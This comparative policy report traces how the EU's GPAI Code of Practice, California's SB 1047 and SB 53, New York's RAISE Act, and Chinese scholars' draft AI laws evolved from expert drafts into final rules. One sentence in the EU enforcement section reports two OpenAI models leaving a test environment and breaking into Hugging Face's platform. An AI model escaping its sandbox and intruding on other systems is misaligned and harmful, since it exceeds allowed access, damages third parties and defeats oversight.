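Unlike the Commission's 2019 expert group, which had a mandate to advise, the thirteen experts who drafted the code had a mandate to write a complete text by a fixed date. All were chairs or vice-chairs of four working groups, and they included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The AI Office gave them legal advice and organisational support.

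Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting in September 2024, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The chairs received 427 written submissions before the first draft, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second.

The Act called for a final code by 2 May 2025, and the experts missed that date by ten weeks. Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally* notes that the third draft, expected in mid-February, had already been late, coming out on 11 March. The date the duties began to apply, 2 August 2025, was a better guide to when the code would be finished. If it had not been ready by then, the Commission could have written common rules itself, which gave the experts a reason to finish.

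The second draft followed the first by only five weeks. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs warned that an unchanged passage might only mean that they had not yet dealt with it. An unchanged passage therefore gave forecasters only weak evidence that the experts had settled a point.

### Four commitments in four versions

| Subject | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
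| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risks that every maker of a systemic-risk model must assess | Six | "Loss of control" renamed "loss of human oversight" | Four, with others on a list to consider | Same four, plus a set procedure for finding others |
| External evaluation | Assessments by independent experts | Exception for models similar to earlier ones | Required before release from November 2025, with exceptions | Required, with similar exceptions |
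| Model documentation | Two measures and a table of items | One commitment | One commitment and a standard form | Same |
| Copyright | 12 sub-measures | 11 measures | 6 measures | 5 measures |

Two law-firm summaries, A&O Shearman's *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI Code of Practice* (2024) and Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's draft AI Code*, together list the six risks in the first draft: cyber attacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over AI, automated AI research, large-scale persuasion, and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, the experts had merged automated research into loss of control, changed persuasion to "harmful manipulation", and moved discrimination to a secondary list that also included risks to privacy, democratic processes and the environment.

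That secondary list was not entirely optional. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) required a company to assess another risk if the company could reasonably foresee its model posing that risk and the risk was specific to the most advanced capabilities. Few cases of discrimination would meet the second condition, since much weaker models can discriminate. The final code kept the four risks and required companies to search for others by a set procedure, which made the secondary list somewhat stronger.

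The external evaluation requirement changed less than its critics wanted. The third draft required companies to have independent assessors test a model before release if it was more capable than any on the market. A company that could not find a qualified assessor could still release the model, but it had to consider the missing evaluation when deciding whether the risk was acceptable. Models no riskier than one already on sale were exempt.

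After release, outside researchers were to get access and protection from legal retaliation. The final code moved the requirement for testing before release from its own commitment to an appendix but kept it mandatory. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) notes that there had been earlier talk of removing the requirement.

The documentation rules changed the least of the four. A table in the first draft listed what to record about a model, including its architecture, training data and energy use, and who should receive each item. The third draft turned this table into a form, and companies were to keep old versions until ten years after withdrawing the model. The draft also limited the AI Office to requesting items strictly necessary for its work.

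The requirements to disclose safety work publicly weakened over successive drafts. The second draft required companies to publish their safety frameworks and model reports, with redactions. The third required publication only where it was necessary to assess or reduce risk, and the final code required only summaries in those cases.

On copyright, the experts softened several rules but tightened others:

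- Pirated material: the first draft asked for reasonable measures to avoid pirate sites, such as those on a Commission watch list. The third narrowed this to sites that European courts or authorities had recognised as piratical. The final code kept roughly that limit but dropped the word "reasonable", so companies must simply exclude those sites.
- Bought or borrowed data: the first draft required checks before a company signed a contract for someone else's dataset. The third asked only for reasonable efforts to find out whether the data's collectors had obeyed robots.txt, the file in which websites tell crawlers what to avoid. The final code has no such rule.
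- Search engines: a duty to ensure that blocking AI crawlers did not make a site harder to find became an encouragement.
- Complaints: the first draft encouraged companies to accept them from rights holders. The third made this a commitment, and it survived.
- Data sources: a duty to give the AI Office, on request, information about sources and permissions disappeared from the copyright rules by the third draft.

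### The first draft against the third

The table applies the same test as for China's personal information law.

| Comparison with the final code | First draft | Third draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Listed risks that stayed on the list | 4 of 6 | 4 of 4 |
| Copyright rules kept in substance | 3 of 12 (25%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Copyright rules kept or changed | 10 of 12 (83%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| Performance indicators for each measure | Expected | Ruled out, correctly |

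The two copyright rates use different units because the third draft often merged several earlier rules into one measure. The first draft was still as good a guide as the third to which copyright subjects would survive, but the two drafts differed on what a company would have to do about them.

The first two drafts did not accurately predict the code's form. The chairs had planned to include performance indicators to measure compliance with each rule, and the second draft, published in December, contained examples. In the third draft, published in March, the chairs dropped the indicators and told readers not to expect any in the final version. A company that had built its compliance programme around the indicators in the second draft would have had to start again.

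LexisNexis' *EU GPAI Code* (2025) reported that fairly modest changes were expected after the third draft in March. This was roughly right for the substance, but the final code merged the draft's 18 commitments into 12.

### Who pushed, and what the chairs said

The chairs explained most of their changes in notes below each commitment in the third draft. These notes are unusually helpful to forecasters because they give reasons as well as new wording. The notes often mention model developers, who complained that regular reviews of their safety frameworks would create too much paperwork, so the chairs cut the reviews back. Other participants doubted there were enough qualified outside evaluators, so the chairs added a grace period until November 2025.

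Some changes did not favour developers. The chairs increased how long companies must keep records of serious incidents from 12 months to 36, because stakeholders had found 12 too short. They also added an exception for models derived from ones already judged safe, but warned that too broad a definition could open "a big loop-hole" and asked for criticism.

Slaughter and May reports that industry bodies still objected to the third draft, calling its external assessments burdensome and disliking its rules on copyright and transparency. Rights holders' associations rejected the same copyright rules as too weak. *3rd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), by the public domain campaign group COMMUNIA, criticised the lack of transparency about copyrighted training data.

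Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, argued in *EU AI Act*, its comments on the first draft, that the risk list gave too much room to "remote and speculative risks", following definitions from some large developers. The experts then removed discrimination, the least speculative item on the list, and kept loss of control. A forecaster who expected public criticism to move the text toward the critics' position would have been wrong here.

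Member states had a more formal role. Their representatives met the chairs through the AI Board, and Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025) notes that the final text needed approval from the Commission and member states. Both confirmed on 1 August 2025 that the code was adequate.

The influence of the US government is harder to measure. Its mission to the EU wrote to the Commission in April 2025 to object to the code, too late to affect the March draft. US officials had publicly criticised European AI regulation before then, but the chairs attribute changes in their notes to "stakeholders" without naming them. After April some rules became weaker and others, such as the one on pirate sites, became firmer. The rule on external evaluation survived, although it would probably have been among the first to go if American pressure had been decisive.

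### The statute had already chosen the subjects

Each of the first draft's 22 measures has at least a partial counterpart in the final code. This is weak evidence of the experts' foresight, because Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act had already fixed the subjects, including the protection of models against theft. Anyone who had read those articles could have listed most of the headings before the experts began.

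Nearly all of the code's documentation rules came from the Act. The first draft's table cited a provision of the Act beside every entry, and the experts mainly added detail, such as the number of parameters a model uses when it runs. The copyright rules added more, including a rule on complaints, because the Act required only a policy that complied with EU law and respected rights holders' opt-outs.

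The list of mandatory risks was the experts' most informative contribution. The Act's definition of systemic risk mentions effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, which is broad enough to support a short list or a long one. Its recitals give examples that include weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control, and harmful bias and discrimination. A forecaster with only the Act could not have known that discrimination would drop off the mandatory list. The first draft included it, but the third left it out, as the final code did.

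The same experts also wrote every version, so their drafts resemble a ministry's successive official drafts more than a professor's proposal to a legislature. No parliament could rewrite the text, and the AI Office advised the experts throughout. The high survival rates show what to expect when experts control the text until the end, but they are weak evidence about drafts that scholars must hand over to someone else.

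### Signatures and first enforcement

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code, according to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* article on Kris Yotam's wiki. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The July 2025 text still appears to be in force, without amendment, in early December 2026. The chairs had recommended a faster route for emergency updates and a review every two years, which would put the first review in mid-2027.

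Enforcement started on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. The AI Office's new powers include demanding documents, evaluating models and ordering corrections (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. For models already on the market when the duties took effect, enforcement does not begin until 2027 (SCL, 2025, *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*). The office had few people for the work, with 36 in its evaluation unit, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

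The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office now expects a company to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. His account suggests that the code has become the standard even for companies that rejected it.

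The code's incident-reporting rule, which survived every draft, had an early test in July 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's platform. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. If he is right, the rule did not give the regulator early warning in this case.

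Some of the wording that survived has also proved unclear. The third draft divided responsibility for risk within a company into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and the final code kept all four. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets that commitment for companies and focuses mostly on these four roles, which it found most in need of clarification.

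## California's frontier AI law: a vetoed bill, an expert report and a statute

California's experts started work after a bill had failed, whereas the EU's experts wrote a code to fill in an existing law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) on 29 September 2024 and asked a group of academics how the state should regulate the most advanced AI systems, known as frontier models. They published a draft report in March 2025 and a final one in June. Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. SB 1047 better predicted which subjects SB 53 would cover, while the report better predicted how lightly SB 53 would treat them.

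### The bill that failed

SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, at a cost above $100 million. That is ten times the amount of computing at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Under the text that lawmakers passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the developer of such a model had to do the following:

- Safety protocol: write one before training began, follow it, and publish a redacted copy.
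- Shutdown: be able to halt training and every copy of the model under its control.
- Duty of care: take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it.
- Audits: hire an independent auditor every year from 2026.
- Incidents: report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours.

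The attorney general could sue for damages. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, the maximum was $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. The bill also protected whistleblowers, required cloud companies to check who was renting enough computing to train a covered model, created a Board of Frontier Models, and planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

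In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected mainly to the bill's scope. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. But he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted".

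For a forecaster, a vetoed bill differs from one that dies in committee. Both chambers had passed SB 1047, so the main thing missing was a text that Governor Gavin Newsom would sign. Newsom had said he wanted some kind of law, which made another attempt likely. On the day of the veto, he announced that he had enlisted experts to help, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

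### A report without articles

Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, led the working group. Like the EU's expert group of 2018, it had a mandate but did not write an expert draft. Its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), offers eight principles but no statutory text, and takes no position on any bill. Its theme is "trust but verify", meaning that companies should disclose more and outsiders should be able to check what they disclose.

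The table sets the main recommendations beside the signed law, whose text is in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025).

| Recommendation of June 2025 | SB 53 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies publish their safety and security practices and their testing before release | Large developers publish a safety framework, and summaries of risk assessments for each new model | Adopted |
| Companies disclose how they obtain training data and how people use their models | Nothing | Absent |
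| Independent third parties assess risks | Companies describe how they use third parties, if they do | Weakened |
| Legal protection for outside researchers who test models | Nothing | Absent |
| Clear whistleblower protection, possibly for more than reports of lawbreaking | Covers reports of catastrophic danger, but only from staff who work on safety risks | Weakened |
| Mandatory incident reports from developers and voluntary ones from users, with a narrow definition at first | Developers report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk; the public may report too | Adopted |
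| No thresholds based on computing alone or on general company size | 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Absent |
| A way to update thresholds and replace the measure | Yearly review by a state department, which can only advise lawmakers | Weakened |

Even the recommendations that were adopted were enacted narrowly. SB 1047 would have required developers to report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, within 72 hours if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. SB 53 requires a report only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. The experts had advised a tight definition of reportable incidents, because too many reports can hide the important ones, but they had also wanted it broad enough to catch unforeseen risks.

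The law departed most clearly from the experts' recommendations on third-party assessment, which they had called essential. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) amended SB 53 to carry out that recommendation by requiring annual audits from 2030, but the requirement had been removed by September. The law's introductory findings repeat the report's sixth principle almost word for word, but they list only two of the report's three key instruments of transparency, leaving out third-party evaluations.

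### The failed bill against the report

The next table starts from the statute and shows which of its main parts a forecaster could have found in each earlier text.

| Part of SB 53 | In SB 1047? | In the report? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published safety framework | Yes, with stricter content | Yes |
| Public report on each new model | No | Yes |
| Incident reporting | Yes | Yes |
| Risk summaries for the state on models used inside the company | In part | In general terms |
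| Whistleblower rules | Yes, for more people | Yes |
| Threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Yes, with a cost test | No, advised against using computing alone |
| Yearly review of thresholds | Yes, through binding regulations | Yes |
| Ban on misleading safety statements | Yes | No |
| Penalties sought by the attorney general | Yes, potentially much higher | No |
| CalCompute | Yes | No |

Of the statute's ten main parts, SB 1047 contained nine (90%) in whole or in part, and the expert report contained six (60%). Eight of the failed bill's thirteen main parts (62%) reappeared in the statute in some form, as did five of the report's eight recommendations (63%), though the division into parts and recommendations is rough.

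SB 53 dropped five parts of SB 1047: the shutdown requirement, the duty of care, the audits, the rules for cloud companies and the Board. These were the most demanding parts, so a company that had used SB 1047 to estimate its costs under SB 53 would have guessed far too high. The expert report was a better guide here, because it recommended none of the five except outside assessment.

SB 1047 and the expert report together were a better guide to the statute than the bill alone. The bill put eight main duties on companies: a safety protocol, a shutdown capability, reasonable care, audits, incident reports, whistleblower protection, a ban on misleading statements and checks on cloud customers. A prediction that all eight would return would have been right about four. A prediction that only those the experts also supported would return would have been right about six, and wrong about audits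 and misleading statements. But nobody wrote down the second rule beforehand, and eight cases are too few to give it much weight.

### Reading for what the governor would accept

Newsom had asked for the report and chosen its three leaders himself, and he could veto any bill, so their advice was the best public indication of what he might sign. The report worked as an upper limit on the law, since almost every duty that SB 53 puts on companies has some basis in it, while lawmakers weakened or dropped several things the report supported.

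Newsom's explanation of the veto was a worse guide. He objected to a law that covered only the biggest models, but SB 53 uses the same computing threshold as the vetoed bill and reserves its main duties for companies with over $500 million in revenue. It also applies regardless of where a model is used. Perhaps scope mattered less to him once the duties were light, or perhaps the yearly review met his demand for adaptability. Either way, a forecaster who took the message literally would have expected a law about risky uses, with no size threshold.

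Lawmakers kept narrowing the bill until the end. In its analysis of 11 September 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes since July. Lawmakers had cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, removed contractors from the whistleblower rules and taken away the attorney general's power to redefine which companies the law covered. They had also raised the revenue threshold for the full set of duties, which had been $100 million. A company with a frontier model and $200 million in revenue would have faced all of those duties in July, but under the final text it mainly has to publish basic facts about each model, report serious incidents and not retaliate against whistleblowers.

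Unlike the Chinese lawmakers who passed the laws on personal information and data security, California's lawmakers lowered the top fine after the first official draft, probably because the governor still had to agree. Adam Billen, speaking for one of the bill's co-sponsors, told a hearing that the last amendments came out of negotiations with Newsom's administration and other interested parties, according to a CalMatters transcript. Outsiders could not watch those talks, so the expert report remained their main evidence of what the administration wanted.

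### Influence in both directions

The similarity between the report and SB 53 does not prove that the experts shaped the law, because the two developed side by side. Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, before the draft report, and the Senate passed it on 28 May, before the final one (Plural's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025)). At that stage it dealt only with whistleblowers and CalCompute, both taken from SB 1047. The experts cited SB 1047 as an attempt to make safety practices more transparent, so some ideas may have passed from that bill into the report and then into SB 53.

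The bill gained its transparency rules in July, three weeks after the final report. Encode AI (2025), a co-sponsor, announced that they would codify the working group's recommendations. This is weak evidence that the report shaped the bill, since the bill's supporters had an obvious reason to credit the governor's own experts. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests only that the report may have given Wiener "the green light".

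The text of SB 53 is better evidence of the experts' influence. Bommasani and colleagues listed three tests for a threshold: whether a company can tell early that the rule covers it, how hard the quantity is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. SB 53 lists the same three, in the same order, for the state department to consider. Voluntary incident reports from the public also appear in both SB 53 and the experts' report but not in SB 1047. The protocols, the whistleblower rules and the developers' incident reports are not evidence of the experts' influence, because Wiener had already proposed them all in 2024.

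Whichever way the ideas travelled, the report showed what the governor's circle found reasonable. But the July bill added little independent evidence, because Wiener was fitting it to the report to win the governor's signature. A report will probably predict legislation less well when lawmakers don't need to follow it to get their bill signed.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York soon tested whether other states would copy SB 53's text. Its legislature had passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by state senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, earlier in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened either to replace the whole text with California's law or to veto the bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). City & State New York (2025) describes a stalemate, after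 which legislative leaders won back some of what she had cut.

Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected in a memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

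New York's amended act closely tracks SB 53, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Both laws divide developers into two tiers and place the heaviest duties on the larger ones (Davis Polk, 2026). But New York requires companies to report an incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. New York's Department of Financial Services can also write further rules, a power that California's lawmakers had denied their attorney general. Unlike SB 53, the New York act has no whistleblower protections. The New York Law Journal (2025) judged that the act goes no further in substance than SB 53, which is fair for the published frameworks but not for the reporting deadline.

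In the autumn of 2025, California's statute was therefore a better guide to New York's final law than the bill New York's legislature had passed. This was unusual, because a bill that has passed both chambers normally becomes law as written or not at all. The governor again made the difference, since she could demand changes in return for her signature and could use California's statute as a model.

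Two states now have a version of SB 53, as two had a version of Virginia's privacy law when other states began to copy it in earnest. The comparison is not exact, because New York's legislators had wanted a stricter law and accepted California's under pressure. Their choice is therefore weak evidence that other legislatures will like the text, though it is better evidence that governors will.

Forecasts about audits can be firmer. SB 1047, the July version of SB 53 and earlier versions of the RAISE Act all required audits, but neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires them as enacted. If the next state's bill includes annual audits, they are probably the part least likely to survive the governor's review.

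## China's planned AI law: several expert drafts and no official text

Three teams of Chinese scholars have published full drafts of a general AI law since August 2023. The government has published none, and Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported on 4 November that China still had no national AI statute. The scholars' drafts agree mainly where they repeat existing Chinese law. They disagree on who should regulate AI and whether companies should need a permit. Meanwhile, officials and judges have settled some of the same questions without a general AI law.

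### Three teams and their contacts with officials

The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research body, published the first draft and called it a model law. Zhou Hui, deputy director of the academy's Cyber and Information Law Research Office, led the team. Version 2.0 followed in April 2024 and version 3.0 in June 2025. In the European Chinese Law Research Hub's Cologne interview, *The making of an Artificial Intelligence Law*, the drafters said they had stayed in constant contact with regulators while writing version 2.0. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, lists thirty authors.

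*Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is a rival draft of 96 articles that appeared in March 2024. According to Global Times, its authors had all worked on legislation before. Six of the seven work at universities, and the other, Cheng Ying, is an engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. None of the seven is among the thirty people who wrote version 3.0 of the CASS draft.

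Zhejiang University's law school and three research institutes issued the newest draft in the autumn of 2026. According to Red Star News's *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026), the team cut the text from 174 articles to 99 over nearly half a year and five rounds of revision. The team also visited more than 20 companies, discussed the text with ministries, and did research for two local regulations in Hangzhou. Version 2.0 came out on 7 November.

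No government body is known to have asked for any of the three drafts. All the teams have had some contact with officials, so such contact does not help a forecaster choose between them. Scholars at a famous institution do not necessarily agree with one another. Zhi Zhenfeng, a law researcher at CASS, argued in Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026) that China should keep regulating AI one field at a time and pass a single law only when conditions are ripe.

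### What the drafts would do

The table compares the drafts on eight subjects. A dash means the Zhejiang drafters gave no detail on that point in their press interviews.

| Subject | CASS model law | March 2024 draft | Zhejiang drafts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regulator | A new National AI Office | Existing ministries, with a coordinating mechanism | – |
| Permits | For everything on a "negative list"; other providers file details with the authorities | Only where another law requires one | Entry conditions that rise with risk; some uses banned |
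| Risk classes | On or off the list | "Critical AI" and the rest, with finer grades to follow | Four levels of capability, four of reliability, three of task impact |
| Foundation models | Outside supervisors and a yearly public report (1.0) | Critical AI above a certain size | – |
| Open source | Encouragement only (1.0); tax breaks and lighter liability (2.0) | Free and open-source AI falls outside the law | – |
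| Copyright in training data | No specific rule (1.0); support for fair use and statutory licences (2.0) | Free use without permission, if it does no unreasonable harm and credits the source | Covers training without permission |
| Liability | Companies that breach their duties pay for harm unless they prove they were not at fault (1.0) | Providers of critical AI must prove they were not at fault; others pay if they breached a duty | Each company answers for the part it controls (2.0, on agents) |
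| AI agents | No specific rules (1.0) | No specific rules, apart from social media bots | Detailed rules (2.0) |

Under the first CASS version, in DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), a company that wanted to sell software for reading hospital scans would need a permit before starting development if the regulator had put such software on the negative list. The regulator could take up to 55 days to decide after accepting the application, and a Chinese citizen would have to run the company.

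Under the March 2024 draft, the AI law itself would require no permit. If ministries designated the software as critical AI, the company would have to register it within seven working days and assess its security risks every year. Doctors could use its output only as a reference.

Under the Zhejiang draft, software would be assessed on whether it was reliable enough for the particular task. Sun Xiaoxia, who leads the university's digital law institute, told Red Star News that AI can, for example, analyse many medical scans quickly but should not handle difficult cases alone. He said a weak system could be moved to simpler work instead of being scrapped. In his theory, risk comes from a mismatch between what a system can do, how reliable it is and what people ask of it.

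That gives 48 possible combinations of levels. Sun acknowledged that the drafters still had to work out how to test reliability and how large a gap counts as a mismatch, so a company could not yet use the scheme to find out its duties.

The CASS draft's negative list has a similar gap. In Webster and Zhou's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China’s Artificial Intelligence Law*, the DigiChina forum on version 1.0, Jason Zhou pointed out that the text did not specify how officials would draw up the list. A list of five items and a list of five hundred would both comply with the draft but would create very different industries. If the final law had a negative list, the CASS team could fairly count its proposal as a success, though most of what companies wanted to know would still depend on what the list contained.

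Only the Zhejiang team has written detailed rules for AI agents, meaning software that plans and carries out tasks for a user. 杨 (2026) explains in *浙大发布《人工智能法》建议稿2.0版* that a user who asks an agent to compare prices at two restaurants has not authorised it to order a meal. The agent would need new authorisation for any wider task. For bank transfers and other acts that are hard to undo, companies would have to build in human confirmation or limits that the user sets in advance.

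The Zhejiang rules also cover the other businesses involved. A platform that already opens an interface to agents could not refuse an agent merely because it came from a competitor. If an agent paid a bill twice, each company in the chain would be liable according to its fault, its control over the step that failed and its contribution to the loss. The company dealing directly with the user would have to accept the complaint, even if another company had caused the error.

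Agents were not yet a common consumer product when the first CASS version came out. The drafts from 2023 and 2024 are therefore a poor guide to how any future law will treat agents, and the Zhejiang text is so far the only one that covers them in detail.

### Where the agreement comes from

The CASS and March 2024 drafts share several provisions. Both apply to foreign activities that affect China and allow countermeasures against countries that discriminate against Chinese AI. They let prosecutors, consumer organisations and officially designated bodies sue in the public interest. They also cap fines at 50 million yuan or a percentage of turnover, and require companies to keep risk records for at least three years.

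All of these rules have close counterparts in the PIPL, including the same three kinds of plaintiff and two tiers of fines. The drafts differ only on the percentage, which is 4% in the first CASS version and 5%, the same as in the PIPL, in the March 2024 draft. This agreement therefore belongs in the baseline.

Other shared passages come from the CAC's rules. The March 2024 draft repeats the duty to improve the quality of training data from the 2023 measures on generative AI. The CASS team said it had incorporated existing regulations into its text and had taken its labelling duty from them.

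Foreign regulation probably explains some of the agreement among the drafts too. The CASS team consulted American, British and EU policy, and took some inspiration from the EU's risk tiers. Every draft puts heavier duties on riskier AI. The law will probably do the same, but that feature adds almost nothing to the baseline prediction.

Lighter treatment of open-source AI may be a better example of agreement that goes beyond existing Chinese law. In the 2023 forum, Qiheng Chen criticised the first CASS version for treating open-source models like any others. The March 2024 draft exempted free and open-source AI altogether. A month later, the second CASS version offered tax incentives, government purchasing and reduced liability. The agreement was not wholly independent, because the CASS team had also drawn on the EU's rules for open source.

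The details of the law are less settled than its general direction. Article 95 of the March 2024 draft excludes free and open-source AI from the law, which would make Article 90's exemption from joint liability unnecessary for most open-source foundation models. Leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek release powerful models openly, so a complete exclusion would leave some of the country's most capable AI outside its AI law. Lawmakers seem more likely to adopt the liability exemption than the exclusion.

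Scholars have written at least six drafts, counting separate versions. Whatever the government eventually proposes, one of them will probably contain something similar, and its drafters will be able to say they predicted it. A fair test would require choosing one version before the government publishes its proposal.

### From a planned bill to "comprehensive legislation"

Official plans and statements give little detail about what the law will contain, but they are the main public evidence of whether and when it will be passed.

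| Date | Source | Wording on AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2023 | State Council plan | Prepare a draft AI law for the Standing Committee |
| September 2023 | Standing Committee's legislative plan | General promise to promote the healthy development of AI |
| 2024 | State Council plan | Draft AI law listed again |
| 2025 | State Council plan | Draft AI law no longer listed |
| March 2026 | Standing Committee's work report | Strengthen research on AI legislation |
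| 11 May 2026 | State Council plan | Speed up comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of AI |
| 11 May 2026 | Standing Committee plan | Research and draft AI projects promptly; review them as circumstances allow |
| July 2026 | National Development and Reform Commission | Speed up the AI law |
| 3 November 2026 | National Development and Reform Commission | Speed up basic, comprehensive AI legislation |

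The Standing Committee's wording on AI legislation grew stronger during 2026. In March it planned only to strengthen research, according to China Daily's *Top legislature supports reform, development through quality legislation* (2026). In May its plan also called for drafting, but listed the subject among reserve projects with no date for a first reading. The State Council's plan of the same day did not restore the 2023 entry for a draft AI law. It referred to "comprehensive legislation", which could mean one statute or something looser.

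The Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, has been the most explicit. 信報's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業* reports that its spokesman Jiang Yi used the words "AI law" in July. In November another of its officials, Wang Ruomeng, paired comprehensive legislation with separate rules on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. If both go ahead, the separate rules may contain the detail and the general law may be a short framework, whereas none of the scholars' drafts is short.

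The agency's prominence and the phrase "healthy development" are only weak evidence that the law will favour industry over control, because the agency does not issue laws and the CAC is likely to have a large say.

### How often planned laws arrive late

In *Authoritarian Gridlock?* (2020), the political scientist Rory Truex measured delay in Chinese lawmaking under Hu Jintao, from 2002 to 2012. About 48% of laws did not pass within the period that the legislative plans set, and about 12% took more than ten years.

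For the AI law, 52% is probably too high a starting point. The Standing Committee's 2023 plan had a general sentence about AI, whereas the PIPL had its own entry in the 2018 plan and passed within 35 months. By December 2026, 43 months after the State Council first listed the AI law, no official draft had appeared. The State Council's intention to prepare a draft has already failed to predict the timing at least twice.

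Truex's figures also come from an earlier political period, and Xi Jinping's government may push laws through faster. Still, his explanation of the delays fits AI rather well. He argues that powerful ministries can block one another and that a sudden rise in public attention can break the deadlock. His main example is the Food Safety Law, which passed in 2009 after contaminated milk powder made many infants ill. Many ministries have a stake in AI, so a scandal could speed up the law more than another draft by scholars.

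### What the authorities settled without an AI law

While the drafts circulated, lawmakers amended the Cybersecurity Law to include a general article on AI. All of its points have counterparts in the first CASS version and the March 2024 draft, but the match has little value for forecasting because government policy had promoted the same things for years. The drafts did not suggest that lawmakers would first address AI in a cybersecurity statute.

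The rules on labelling AI-generated content match the March 2024 draft more closely. The CAC and three other bodies issued them in March 2025, and they took effect that September. They require visible labels for users and hidden ones in a file's data, and forbid people to remove them maliciously. Article 48 of the draft had proposed both kinds of label and a similar ban. But the CAC's 2022 regulation on deep synthesis had already required marks on synthetic content, with conspicuous ones where the public might be misled, and had banned their removal. Compared with that regulation, the draft's main contribution was to make hidden labels part of a general AI law.

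The Supreme People's Court published an opinion on 7 September 2026 on how judges should handle AI disputes, including who is liable. Shen Weixing, a law professor at Tsinghua University, explained it in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026). Companies are liable only if they are at fault, and those who publish open-source AI can avoid liability because they give it away and cannot control what others do with it. When a car with driver assistance crashes, the driver, manufacturer and seller share the damages according to their responsibility, or equally if that cannot be determined.

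On open source, the March 2024 draft and the second CASS version both predicted the right direction two years ahead. The drafts were less accurate on the burden of proof. The March 2024 draft would have made providers of critical AI prove they were not at fault, and the first CASS version would have gone further. Shen described an ordinary fault rule, which is also the default in the Civil Code, so existing law was the better predictor. He said the main worry during the drafting was that rules might hold back the technology. A future AI law could still reverse the burden of proof, but its drafters would have to overcome the same objection.

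A revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, still a draft, went to the Standing Committee on 25 August 2026. According to People's Daily's *十四届全国人大常委会第二十四次会议审议多部法律草案和报告* (2026), self-driving cars would have to pass a test on following traffic rules and then register before using public roads. Manufacturers or importers would be responsible for a car's traffic violations. Article 75 of the March 2024 scholars' draft also required approval for self-driving cars, but did not settle who is responsible for violations.

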